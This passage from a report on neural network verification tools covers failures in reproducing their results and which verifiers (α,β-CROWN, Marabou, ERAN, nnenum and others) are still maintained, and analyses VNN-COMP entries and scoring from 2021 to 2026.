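Crash rates varied widely between verifiers with default settings and the versions available in September 2023. On 2,500 MNIST problems, only VeriNet crashed, on 8.1% of them. On 3,300 CIFAR-10 problems, nnenum crashed on 81.8%, VeriNet on 22.3%, α,β-CROWN on 8.9% and OVAL-BaB on none. Spek counts crashes as timeouts in the tables of running times. Nearly all of nnenum's 2,701 timeouts on CIFAR-10 were therefore crashes, since 81.8% of 3,300 problems is about 2,700.

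This also casts doubt on other comparisons. In König's study, nnenum solved only 76 of 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems. The two studies used somewhat different networks and started the tool in different ways, but some of the problems that König counts as unsolved may also have been crashes, which more time would not have prevented.

Changing the settings made the tools less reliable. Spek ran α,β-CROWN on MNIST problems with randomly chosen settings and got an unexplained error in 30% of cases. No verifier in the framework had a clear list of valid settings, and some settings were valid only for certain types of network.

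Eighteen months later, Auto-Verify itself needed repairs. For *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*, a bachelor's thesis from the same institute, Cotino (2025) began by running the framework's tests. The run failed before any test started because a testing add-on did not work with newer versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests. Cotino pinned both to older versions, but calls this temporary because pytest was already a major version ahead. The installer for VeriNet had also stopped working and needed a newer library.

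Cotino then found a more serious fault in Auto-Verify. The tool can tune each verifier's settings, but when it started several verifiers together, it did not pass on the tuned settings, so each verifier ran with its defaults. No error appeared, and Cotino noticed only because a tuned copy of α,β-CROWN took almost exactly as long as an untuned one on every problem. Adding one line of code fixed the fault.

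The fault may have affected Spek's results. Spek found that tuned combinations of verifiers did no better than untuned ones on MNIST and clearly worse on CIFAR-10, and attributed this to long running times, varied problems and error-prone tools. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the tuned combination contained two copies of α,β-CROWN with supposedly different settings, which were fastest on 49.4% and 47.0% of the solved problems. Two identical copies would probably split the problems about equally. If the fault already existed in 2023, the tuned and untuned settings Spek compared were both the defaults.

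Tuning still did not help after the fault was repaired. Cotino compared combinations of one to three tuned copies of nnenum with a single copy on default settings. The default copy timed out on 143 of the MNIST test problems, while the tuned combinations timed out on 320 to 389. The tuned combinations were slower even on the problems that Auto-Verify had used to tune them, so the search for settings may have had another problem.

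Spek, Cotino and König all worked at Leiden with overlapping supervisors, and all three used servers with the same model of processor. Their success with these verifiers is therefore little evidence of whether a user elsewhere could run them on a different machine.

### The SV-COMP 2025 reproduction

Reproduction is more systematic for ordinary software verifiers. *SV-COMP’25 Reproduction Report (Competition Contribution)* (2025) appeared at TACAS in the same year as the competition it examines. The reproduction was meant to confirm the competition's results, test how well they hold up in other computing environments and uncover hidden dependencies. It was also meant to help other competitions, so it is relevant to VNN-COMP.

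Anyone rerunning SV-COMP has much better material than Moulton and colleagues had, because the organisers deposited linked archives on Zenodo. One, *Results of the 14th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2025)*, holds result files, logs and tables. Others hold the benchmarks, the witnesses that the verifiers produced, and a snapshot of each tool's archived version and options. Someone rerunning a verifier can compare its new log for each problem with the original. Moulton and colleagues compared percentages from a website. With a result for each image, they could have checked whether the 7.87-point gap came from different answers or only from a smaller sample.

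The reproduction took place in the same year, so it can show whether results carry over to another machine but not how well the tools work years later. The ARCH-COMP evaluations have the same limit.

### Causes of failure

The table sorts the failures in these accounts by cause. The last column covers whether a sealed Docker image from the time of publication would have prevented each failure. Moulton and colleagues recommend such images, though not as a substitute for good documentation.

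| Cause | Documented case | What the user sees | Would an image have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required version is hard to find | m4, GMP and MPFR for VeriGauge (Moulton and colleagues) | Installation stops | Yes |
| A package contains code for an older language | Python 2 print call in cdd (Moulton and colleagues) | Installation stops | Yes |
| A newer library lacks a function | TensorFlow's contrib module (Moulton and colleagues) | The verifier needs an old library | Yes |
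| The software rejects newer Python versions | DNNV accepts nothing above Python 3.9 | Installation stops | Yes |
| The developers' own tests stop working | pytest and its add-on in Auto-Verify (Cotino) | No test starts | Yes |
| The GPU or its driver is too new | RTX 4090 with VeriGauge (Moulton and colleagues) | The verifier cannot reach the GPU | No, since the driver is outside the image |
| The machine has too little memory | A request for 18.5 GB on an 8 GB card (Moulton and colleagues) | Linux kills the process | No |
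| The verifier does not support the network | Neurify with three-dimensional images (König); nnenum on CIFAR-10 (Spek) | An unsolved problem or a crash | No |
| Valid settings are undocumented | Random settings for α,β-CROWN (Spek) | An unexplained error | No |
| Instructions do not lead to the published result | "Empirical robust accuracy" in VeriGauge (Moulton and colleagues) | The result is missing | No |
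| A fault has no visible symptom | Tuned settings that never reached the verifiers (Cotino) | Plausible but wrong numbers | No |

An image would have prevented five of the eleven failures, all involving packages or programming languages. It would not have made VeriGauge work on the RTX 4090, and it would have preserved Auto-Verify's fault. Most of the other causes produce a crash, a missing result or an unsolved problem, so the user knows that something went wrong. Auto-Verify's fault was hidden, and Cotino found it only by plotting tuned running times against default ones. Artifact reviewers with a fixed set of scripts would have little reason to make that check.

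## Repository records of which verifiers are maintained

Cotino fixed the worst fault in Auto-Verify with one line of code, but it took someone who was working on the program to find it. Many failures in old verifiers are similarly minor for a person who knows the code but stop everyone else, so it matters whether a verifier still has such a person. Repositories, project pages and competition reports show, with some gaps, whether thirteen of the best-known tools do.

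### Thirteen verifiers, sorted

In the table, a verifier counts as maintained if people from the original group have worked on it, taught it or entered it in a competition in the past two years. It counts as silent if there has been no such activity and no known notice from its developers about its future.

Ladner and colleagues list the team and repository for each tool that entered VNN-COMP in 2026. Ecosyste.ms, a service that copies the metadata of public repositories, gives the dates of the latest changes to NNV, and its *MIPVerify* page gives them for MIPVerify. Most of the other information comes from READMEs and project pages. The developers of Vehicle, a language for stating properties of neural networks, also reviewed the available verifiers to decide which ones to support, and Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* gives their reasons for the tools they rejected in April 2023.

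| Status | Verifier and group | First paper or release | Latest sign of work | Declared requirements | Present maintainer | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept up by the same group | α,β-CROWN (Illinois and others) | 2021 | Competition version, July 2026 | Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later, for its library auto_LiRPA | Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang | None |
| Kept up by the same group | Marabou (Hebrew University, Stanford) | 2019 | Busy repository, September 2024; tutorial, July 2026 | C++ with a Python package | The groups of Guy Katz and Clark Barrett | None |
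| Kept up by the same group | NeuralSAT (George Mason) | 2023 | Competition version, July 2026 | Python, Gurobi | Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen | None |
| Kept up by the same group | NNV (Vanderbilt) | 2018 | Change on 22 January 2026; competition version, July 2026 | MATLAB | Samuel Sasaki and Taylor Johnson, with others | n2v, from the same group |
| Kept up by the same group | PyRAT (CEA-List) | 2023 | Competition version, July 2026 | Python; closed source | Augustin Lemesle and four others | None |
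| Kept up, by the group's own account | VeriNet (Imperial College) | 2020 | Competition entry, 2022 | PyTorch 1.1.0 in the first open version | SAIL group | None |
| Kept up, by the group's own account | Venus (Imperial College) | 2020 | Paper, 2021 | A MILP solver | SAIL group | None |
| Handed to new people | nnenum (Stony Brook) | 2020 | Competition version, July 2026 | Python 3, GLPK | Doug Wehbe and Eli Pregerson, with Stanley Bak | None |
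| Replaced by a successor | Reluplex (Stanford) | 2017 | Unmaintained by April 2023 | Listed in a text file | Nobody | Marabou |
| Replaced by a successor | ERAN (ETH Zurich) | 2018 | README seen in April 2024, newest paper from 2022 | Python 3.6 and TensorFlow 1.11 or later, Gurobi 9.1.2 | Mark Niklas Müller, according to the README | MN-BaB |
| Silent | MN-BaB (ETH Zurich) | 2022 | Adapted version of the 2022 competition entry, seen in April 2026 | Python 3.7, tested on Ubuntu 18.04 | None named | None |
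| Silent | OVAL-BaB (Oxford) | 2021 | Outsiders ran it in September 2023 | Packages without version limits | None named | None |
| Silent | MIPVerify (MIT) | 2019 | Release in about March 2024; version 0.5.4 was the newest in September 2025 | Julia | Vincent Tjeng's account holds the code | None |

The table has no row for verifiers whose own developers declared them unmaintained. Vehicle calls Reluplex unmaintained but names Marabou as its replacement in the same line. Developers seldom post a notice that their verifier is unmaintained. The ERAN README had none in April 2024 and the MN-BaB README had none in April 2026, although both list software that is many years old. A notice takes a few minutes to write, but nobody gains from it, and the person who could write it has often left.

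The five tools in the first group are maintained under different arrangements. PyRAT belongs to CEA-List, a public research institute, and one of its five developers works for a software company, OCamlPro. It therefore depends less on a doctoral student's timetable than the others do. But its source is closed, so no outsider could take over if CEA-List stopped maintaining it.

NeuralSAT has a team of two, Duong and his professor, Nguyen, and has not yet been handed over to new maintainers. It may be easier to hand over than most verifiers because it needs no tuning for each set of problems. A tool that depends on carefully chosen settings loses some of its performance when the person who chose them leaves.

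NNV's developers are writing its replacement, n2v. The same four people entered both tools in 2026, and they could abandon NNV, as happened with Reluplex, if they decide not to maintain both. NNV's repository dates from August 2018 and had 18 tagged versions as of January 2026. Verivital's *Releases*, from the Vanderbilt laboratory's GitHub page, includes a July 2024 version entered in that year's VNN-COMP, an October version that accompanies a paper on fairness, and a December version submitted for an artifact evaluation. Anyone who wants to repeat one of those papers can download the matching code. However, the list mostly records when the group published, so a long gap between releases might only mean that a paper took longer to write.

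One person has largely maintained MIPVerify. In May 2024, five years after the paper, Ecosyste.ms counted 273 commits by six committers, and the newest release was about two months old. nbviewer's *MIPVerify.jl* also lists branches that CompatHelper opened in 2020 and 2021. CompatHelper is a program that proposes a change when one of the tool's dependencies has a new version. This automates a small part of maintenance, but somebody still has to accept the change and check that the verifier works afterwards.

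### Imperial College's list

The SAIL group at Imperial College London, formerly called VAS, lists Venus, VeriNet and MCMAS (a checker for systems of several interacting agents) on its *Software* page as packages it is "actively maintaining". The page lists packages that the group no longer maintains under a separate heading. Few groups make this distinction publicly.

The claim about Venus and VeriNet is hard to confirm. The page was online in July 2026, but its account of VeriNet ends with second place in the 2021 competition and omits the third place that VNN-COMP announced for 2022. The newest papers it cites for either tool are also from 2021. SAIL would probably have updated the descriptions if it were still working on the tools, so the list shows that SAIL has not given them up but not that anyone there would repair them.

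SAIL (2020) reported entering both tools in the first competition, where they were among the best on several benchmarks. Neither tool entered in 2026. Assured Autonomy's *Venus* repository lists two contributors, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Elena Botoeva. Botoeva is now at the University of Kent, where she and Max Peeperkorn are developing a new verifier called Bright.

VeriNet's developers, the VAS Group, posted a notice on their *VeriNet Open Source* repository saying that this first open version is outdated and should not be used for benchmarking, with a link to the newer one. Without that notice, someone comparing a new verifier with VeriNet could easily have used the slow old version and reported a flattering result. König's study had a mild form of this problem because DNNV installed an older VeriNet.

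### ERAN

ERAN, the ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks, collected the methods of its developer, SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, in one program. The README cites eight papers from 2018 to 2022, and users choose a method with a command-line option. The group also incorporated its first analyzer, AI2, into ERAN and asks researchers to compare their tools with ERAN instead of AI2.

ERAN's README lists Python 3.6 or higher and TensorFlow 1.11 or higher, which nominally allows versions released after the group tested ERAN. Ecosyste.ms' *mbp28 / eran* records the package list from an outside user's copy. The list fixes onnx at version 1.5.0, from 2019, and sets no version for TensorFlow, PyTorch or NumPy. Installing from it today would combine that onnx release with the newest compatible releases of the others, a mixture the developers never tried.

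Ecosyste.ms' *cherrywoods / eran* describes a copy in which another user removed the limit. It accepts any version of onnx and requires ONNX Runtime 1.7.0 or later. Verifiers without a maintainer are often repaired this way. One person fixes the fault in their own copy, but it remains in the official version, so the next user has to find the copy or repeat the work.

The installation script also compiles GMP, MPFR and cddlib from source before it gets to ELINA, ERAN's own library. It downloads MPFR from the laboratory's server, so if ETH removes that file, the script will fail for everyone.

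ERAN continued after its first main author left. Gagandeep Singh was first author of the four earliest papers, all from 2018 and 2019. By April 2024 the README gave addresses for him at the University of Illinois and VMware, and listed him as the contact for ELINA only. The lead contact was Mark Niklas Müller, first author of the 2022 paper on PRIMA, the last major method added to ERAN. Martin Vechev, who heads the laboratory, is an author of all eight papers, and his presence probably made this handover possible. But the README lists nine contacts and assigns five of them to single parts of the program, such as the GPU code or the analysis of rotated images. Once those people left, it's doubtful that anyone could have repaired all of it.

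Müller and Vechev then wrote a new verifier with Claudio Ferrari and Nikola Jovanović. MN-BaB, published in 2022, uses the constraints from PRIMA in branch and bound on a GPU. It came second in that year's competition, and König replaced ERAN with it. SRI Lab's *MN-BaB* documents a version adapted for networks trained with SABR, a training method that makes networks easier to verify. By then the laboratory was using the verifier in its research on training. Like ERAN, MN-BaB needs ELINA and Gurobi, and it runs on Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2023.

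SRI Lab is still active, with 135 repositories on GitHub in July 2026. The recently active ones include AI agents that write proofs in the Lean language and a framework for generating tasks that test AI-written code, but no neural network verifier. So ERAN continued through one change of students under a permanent supervisor, and the group's change of interests explains its end better than an author's departure or a shortage of staff does.

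### Reluplex and Marabou

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex in 2017 and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. These benchmark problems have stayed in use much longer than the program. The ERAN README refers readers to the Reluplex paper to see which ACAS Xu network goes with each property, and VNN-COMP still used ACAS Xu networks in 2026.

Two years later the same researchers replaced Reluplex with Marabou, which accepts more types of network and can divide its work among several processors. *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues) has thirteen authors, with Katz as the corresponding author. By then Katz was at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem while Barrett remained at Stanford, so either professor could have kept the project going if the other had lost interest.

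*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the second major version. Haoze Wu, a student who had been ninth of the thirteen authors in 2019, took over as lead author. Only five of those thirteen are among the seventeen authors in 2024, and Katz and Barrett come last, where supervisors are usually listed. Wu has since moved to Amherst College and VMware Research, so the project has already had another departure.

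Marabou's 2024 records show much more activity than those of any other university verifier here. Ecosyste.ms' *maraboupy-neuralnetworkverification* listed 1,094 commits by 46 committers as of May. The busiest account had made about half of them, whereas Shriver made nearly all the commits to DNNV. In September, Ecosyste.ms' *NeuralNetworkVerification / Marabou issue stats* listed 72 issues (fault reports or requests) from 32 people over the past year. Eleven accounts had proposed 104 code changes.

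Some of these numbers overstate how well Marabou is maintained. Bots proposed 40 of the 176 code changes since the project began. Issues opened in the past year took an average of 21 days to close, compared with 10 months for all issues, but this exaggerates the improvement because none of the newer issues could have taken more than a year, and the slow ones were still open and so left out of the average. Even allowing for this, dozens of people were using Marabou and getting replies.

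Some of those users became developers. Marabou is the only verifier that Vehicle lists as supported, and Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who work on Vehicle, co-authored Marabou 2.0. If a change to Marabou breaks Vehicle, they have both a reason to repair it and the knowledge. ERAN had users too, but those who made the two outside copies described above repaired their own versions without improving the original.

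Public funding may also have helped, but it doesn't distinguish the verifiers that are still maintained from the rest. The website of Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, lists Marabou among its tools. The programme also funded part of the work on Venus, which has shown little activity since 2021.

Isac (2026) taught Marabou at a workshop in July 2026, in the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. The tool can be installed with a single pip command. Marabou did not enter that year's competition, so anyone judging verifiers by the list of entrants would have missed it. The tutorial doesn't show how much repair work still goes on, and the most recent figures for that are two years old.

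### nnenum

Stanley Bak published nnenum in 2020. SLEBoK's catalogue entry for nnenum links to the repository in Bak's own account and to his CAV paper. In 2026, Doug Wehbe, Eli Pregerson and Bak entered nnenum in the competition. Wehbe and Pregerson are at Stony Brook University, where Bak is on the faculty.

Ladner and colleagues report that in that year the new team reduced the memory nnenum needs for convolutional layers and added partial support for residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Many image networks use both. Work on image networks was overdue, because nnenum crashed on most of the CIFAR-10 problems in Spek's tests. Nobody has rerun those tests to see whether the crashes have stopped.

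Bak moved from writing nnenum to supervising its development, so the project has not lost its first author. When Wehbe and Pregerson had a question about code from 2020, the person who wrote it was in their department, which made the handover much easier than it would have been for the next ERAN student.

The design of nnenum also leaves less to repair each year. It runs on ordinary processors and uses GLPK, a free solver, while most competing verifiers need a graphics card and several need Gurobi. It avoids the GPU driver problems that Moulton's team could not overcome with VeriGauge, but it is slower than the best GPU verifiers on large networks.

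There are at least three versions of *nnenum*. Bak's original is in his account, the 2026 version is in Wehbe's, and the Vanderbilt group keeps a copy under Verivital. The catalogue leads to the original, which has the 2026 improvements only if somebody has copied them back. Wehbe and Bak also wrote vibecheck, a new verifier that finished second in 2026, while nnenum finished eleventh. That gap may make it hard to find nnenum's next maintainer.

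### α,β-CROWN

Work on α,β-CROWN began in 2020, according to Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. VNN-COMP (2021) lists nine team members from four universities. Three of them, Huan Zhang, Kaidi Xu and Shiqi Wang, have asterisks by their names, apparently as joint leaders. The 2026 team also has nine members, all at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Zhang is the only person on both lists.

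Zhang was at Carnegie Mellon University in 2021 and is now a professor at Illinois, where he advises the α,β-CROWN team, with Xiangru Zhong as student lead. The tool's development moved with him. Xu and Wang, the other two original leaders, are no longer on the team, but the verifier has kept winning competitions. Whether it could continue without Zhang is unknown. The author of nnenum also became a professor and kept his program. ERAN's first main author became a professor at Illinois too, but ERAN stayed with the laboratory in Zurich.

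α,β-CROWN has a further advantage, which is that maintaining it produces papers. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, present a way to shrink the set of inputs that the verifier still has to consider, and the new code is part of α,β-CROWN. Duo Zhou, one of the two joint first authors, was on the 2026 competition team. A student at Illinois can therefore publish a method and improve the shared tool with the same work, while at ETH the next good idea led to a new program. The size of the group matters as well. Ladner and colleagues name five people who worked on the verifier in 2026 without touching the competition benchmarks, in addition to the nine on the team. If one of the fourteen leaves, the others still know the code.

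MathWorks offers a package that lets MATLAB users call α,β-CROWN, so its paying customers can run into faults in the verifier and complain. This gives MathWorks an interest in keeping the tool working, but it doesn't mean that MathWorks employees repair it.

A busy project can be less convenient for outsiders to build on than a quiet one. Vehicle's developers rejected α,β-CROWN in April 2023 for "Limited compatibility, no versioning or distribution". This meant that there was no numbered release that Vehicle could rely on and no package that its users could install automatically, so the developers would have had to follow every change themselves. Users who follow α,β-CROWN's *Instructions for running the VNN-COMP benchmarks* from January 2025 still have to copy the code from GitHub, delete any old environment and create a new one with fixed package versions. That works well for people who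 run the verifier by hand, but less well for programs that have to call it.

### What commit dates cannot show

The date of a repository's last commit is the figure people check first, but it is meaningful only alongside the date the data was collected. Ecosyste.ms' *alpha-beta-CROWN* gives 13 April 2024 as the date of the last change to α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier in the field, and describes it as about two years ago. The service last copied the repository's data on that same day, so it could not have recorded later changes, and the entry is not evidence that the verifier has been abandoned.

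A repository's "updated" date can look recent when nobody has touched the code, because GitHub also changes it when somebody edits the project's description or stars it. DNNF, a program that searches for counterexamples, was written by DNNV's lead developer, David Shriver. Its Ecosyste.ms record has an "updated" date of April 2023, but its code last changed in August 2022.

Automatic scores have the same weakness. The record for DNNF includes a report from Scorecard, a program that grades open-source projects on good practice. In August 2025 Scorecard gave DNNF 0 out of 10 for maintenance because it found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days. The grade was fair, since nobody was maintaining DNNF, but a finished program that needed no changes for three months would also get 0. Nor does the grade show whether the developer is still working on verifiers. Shriver, who developed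 DNNF, entered the 2026 competition with Agate, a new verifier that adapts an idea from DNNF.

The same record includes the fraction of commits made by people other than the busiest committer, a measure of how widely work on a project is shared. DNNF's score of 0.35 is too high because the measure counts Shriver as two people. He made 119 of the 122 commits under two email addresses, and counting him once would lower the score to about 0.02. MIPVerify, which has six committers, scores 0.355, and that score could easily have the same error.

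Marabou's records can mislead in another way. Its current Python package is called maraboupy, but an older one with a longer name is still available. In May 2024 the older package had gone about three years without a release and had 16 downloads in a month. Someone who found it first might conclude that Marabou had been abandoned since 2021, even though the project was at its busiest.

A verifier can still work after its repository stops being updated. König's group ran Neurify, BaB and VeriNet on thousands of problems years after their papers were published, using a cluster whose software was old enough to run them. A verifier should keep working as long as the operating system, libraries and hardware stay the same. How precisely the developers recorded what the program needs is a more useful guide than the date of the last update. Vehicle notes that VeriNet comes with a file of exact package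 versions, so a user can rebuild the environment. OVAL's package list has no version limits, and the requirements of Planet, an early verifier, are package names for Ubuntu 17.04, released in 2017.

An active repository has the opposite problem, because every change can alter the results. Shortly before the 2026 deadline, Agate's developer introduced a fault into the code that writes out counterexamples, and the tool returned invalid ones during the competition. In a commit history, that change would look like healthy activity. Continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and tests the program after each change, catches some of these faults. Vehicle reported that Marabou used continuous integration and that NNV, ERAN, VeriNet, OVAL and auto_LiRPA did not.

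Even good tests rarely repeat a paper's experiments, which may take weeks. But NNV has tagged versions, so anyone can check whether its 2024 competition results still hold by running the July 2024 version and the current one on the same problems, with the same time limit, and comparing the verdicts one by one.

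## Competition records from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, the first year of VNN-COMP, each team ran its own verifier on its own computers. Since 2021 the organisers have run every entry themselves, so a verifier that no longer installs cannot take part. For several verifiers, one of these later entries is the best dated evidence that the program ran on a machine its developers did not own. One of NNV's tagged versions is the code its developers entered in 2024.

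### What a team has to hand over

The competition follows the same timetable each year. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited teams in February and said they could take part without attending the conference in Lisbon. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers settled the rules in May, participants proposed benchmarks (sets of related problems) between April and June, and tools were due in mid-July. The organisers presented the results on 24 July.

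A team submits its code with scripts that install and run the tool without the developers' help. The installation script has to set up the tool on a fresh machine and obtain any licence it needs. A preparation script gets the tool ready for a problem, and an execution script starts it with a network in ONNX, a property in VNN-LIB and a time limit. The team has to automate any manual installation steps before July.

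The organisers rent machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and each team chooses one of three types that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no GPU. Another has 32 processors, 128 GB of memory and an Nvidia A10G card with 24 GB. The third has 8 processors, 61 GB of memory and an older V100 card with 16 GB. In 2026 ten tools used the A10G machine, three used the one without a GPU, and none used the V100. Anyone can rerun an entry by renting the same type of machine for as long as Amazon offers it, whereas Moulton's team had to find a GTX 1080.

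Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits should total no more than six hours. ACAS Xu, for example, has 186 problems with 116 seconds each, or just under six hours. The organisers don't enforce the cap strictly, since two benchmarks in 2026 totalled 11.5 and 15 hours. The organisers also measure each tool's startup time on trivial networks and add it to the tool's time limits. In 2026, startup times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a newcomer from the University of New South Wales.

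### Ten points or minus 150

A correct verdict, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. An incorrect verdict loses 150 points. The organisers raised this penalty after 2022. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns no points.

The competition then divides a tool's points on each benchmark by the best tool's points and multiplies by 100. A tool with a negative total gets zero. On SoundnessBench in 2026, one wrong answer put α,β-CROWN behind Vibecheck, a new tool. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 problems correctly and one incorrectly, for 590 − 150 = 440 points. Vibecheck answered only 53 correctly but none incorrectly, for 530 points. Vibecheck scored 100 and α,β-CROWN scored 83.0.

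Every benchmark has the same weight, however many problems it contains. In 2026 one correct answer was worth 8.3 points on a benchmark with 12 problems and less than 0.1 on safeNLP, which has 1,080. Since 2024 the organisers have given no bonus for speed. A team therefore gains more by supporting a new type of network than by making its tool slightly faster on familiar ones. Supporting new types is also a large part of keeping a verifier useful.

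If at least half of the participants vote for a benchmark, it counts towards the main ranking, called the regular track. The others go into an extended track, which is ranked separately. In 2026, there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample that works. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this caused trouble because rounding could make the same counterexample give different outputs on different hardware. It gives two rankings, one with a small tolerance and one without, and NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place between them. Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample must respect the input limits exactly. A counterexample whose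 output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

### Who entered, and who came back

The table covers the years in which the organisers ran the tools. It leaves out randgen, a script that tries random inputs, which the organisers included in the 2021 ranking for comparison.

| Tools | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
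|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| NNV | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Marabou | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| VeriNet, Debona | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| OVAL, ERAN, Venus, NeuralVerification.jl, RPM, DNNF | ✓ | | | | | |
| FastBATLLNN | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| MN-BaB, CGDTest, PeregriNN, VeraPak, AveriNN | | ✓ | | | | |
| PyRAT, NeuralSAT | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| CORA | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
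| NeVer2 | | | | ✓ | | |
| SobolBox | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| ACT, Agate, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple, vibecheck | | | | | | ✓ |
| **Number of tools** | 12 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 13 |

Of the twelve tools entered in 2021, five returned in 2022, four in 2023, four in 2024, and the same three in 2025 and 2026. Those three are α,β-CROWN, nnenum and NNV. OVAL, ERAN, Venus, NeuralVerification.jl, RPM and DNNF did not return after 2021. VeriNet and Debona last entered in 2022, and Marabou in 2024.

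A tool can leave the competition without being abandoned, as Marabou did. In other cases, developers returned without their earlier tools. David Shriver entered DNNF in 2021 and Agate in 2026. Elena Botoeva, one of the two contributors to the Venus repository, was on the NeVer2 team in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and on the Bright team in 2026. Christopher Brix, who wrote Debona, became an organiser.

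Most of the tools that did not return the next year had entered in 2021 or 2022. Five of the twelve tools from 2021 returned the next year, as did four of the eleven from 2022, six of the seven from 2023, six of the eight from 2024 and all seven from 2025. Between 2021 and 2025, 23 tools entered, 13 of them only once. Of those 13, only SobolBox returned in 2026. VNN-COMP's website advertises more than 50 participants. That number probably counts entries, since 29 tools made 58 entries from 2021 to 2026.

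The table also omits tools that failed before the deadline. SobolBox's developer describes it as the successor to INNVerS, which two students in India wrote for the 2021 competition and never submitted. In 2025 eight teams submitted tools, but one withdrew during the evaluation, so the results cover seven.

Ladner and colleagues write that eleven teams submitted tools in 2026 but list thirteen tools, probably because two groups entered two each. The same four people at Vanderbilt entered NNV and n2v, and Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook worked on both nnenum and vibecheck.

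### The established tools in 2026

Seven of the 2026 entrants had competed before. The table shows their places in the last three competitions. The number of regular benchmarks rose from 16 in 2025 to 24 in 2026, which raised the maximum score from 1,600 to 2,400 points, so the table also shows each score as a share of the maximum.

| Tool | Place in 2024 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Share of maximum, 2025 | Share of maximum, 2026 |
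|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 | 77% | 76% |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 | 89% | 72% |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 48% |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 | 62% | 44% |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 | 46% | 20% |
| SobolBox | – | 7 | 12 | 37% | 19% |

The shares depend on which benchmarks the participants voted for and how well the best tool did on each, so a small change between years means little. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth partly because of penalties. It answered 89% of the safeNLP problems correctly, but the penalties for its wrong verdicts reduced its score there to zero. Without those penalties, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

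NNV has kept fifth place while the competition has grown. It solved 1,101 problems in the regular track in 2025 and 1,991 in 2026. nnenum solved fewer problems in 2026 (1,378) than in 2025 (1,596), although it scored on more benchmarks. The two nnenum entries came from different students. Ali Arjomandbigdeli, who entered it in 2024 and 2025, had added a faster way of computing bounds. That feature is missing from the description of the 2026 version by Wehbe, Eli Pregerson and Bak. The new team may have started from an older copy of the code and so lost the improvement.

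α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points in the extended track, followed by PyRAT with 478, NNV with 271 and CORA with 158. NeuralSAT, nnenum and SobolBox do not appear in that ranking.

### What a simple baseline solved

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, one of the 2026 organisers, entered a deliberately simple verifier called SuperSimple. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging an input in the direction most likely to break the property. If that fails, it tries to prove the property with two rounds of bound propagation, using auto_LiRPA, the library inside α,β-CROWN. It does not use branch and bound, so it returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. Kaulen ran it on the machine without a GPU. He wanted to estimate how far a non-expert with modest equipment could get, and to find benchmarks that have become too easy.

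SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track (46%), while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%). safeNLP, a benchmark with tiny networks, raised SuperSimple's overall rate by accounting for 823 of its solved problems. On the other 23 benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 728 of 2,293 problems (32%).

With a simple search, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but it completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It proved no properties on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which use larger image networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems, so that benchmark hardly distinguishes a good verifier from a basic one.

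SuperSimple came ninth, ahead of nnenum and SobolBox, even though it lost all its points on one benchmark for wrong verdicts. Its rank is partly a result of counting benchmarks equally, but it also solved more problems than nnenum. It needed little code because a library maintained by the α,β-CROWN team does most of its computation. Anyone who needs only quick answers on small networks may be better off with a short program built on a maintained library than with an older complete verifier.

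### Who pays

Entrants do not pay for the AWS machines that produce the final results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge funding for the 2026 computation from SafeIntelligence, which sells software for validating AI models, and MathWorks, which makes MATLAB. MathWorks has a commercial interest in the field because CORA and NNV run on MATLAB, but its money helped pay for every entrant's runs.

The competition is becoming more expensive to run. If every tool had attempted every benchmark, there would have been 160 combinations of tool and benchmark in 2024, 175 in 2025 and 390 in 2026. The 2026 time limits add up to 147.5 hours per tool, so thirteen tools running to the limit on every benchmark would need about 1,900 machine hours, or 80 days on a single machine. The final runs took less time than this because many problems finish in seconds and most tools skipped some benchmarks. Teams also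 add to the cost by testing their tools on the system before the deadline.

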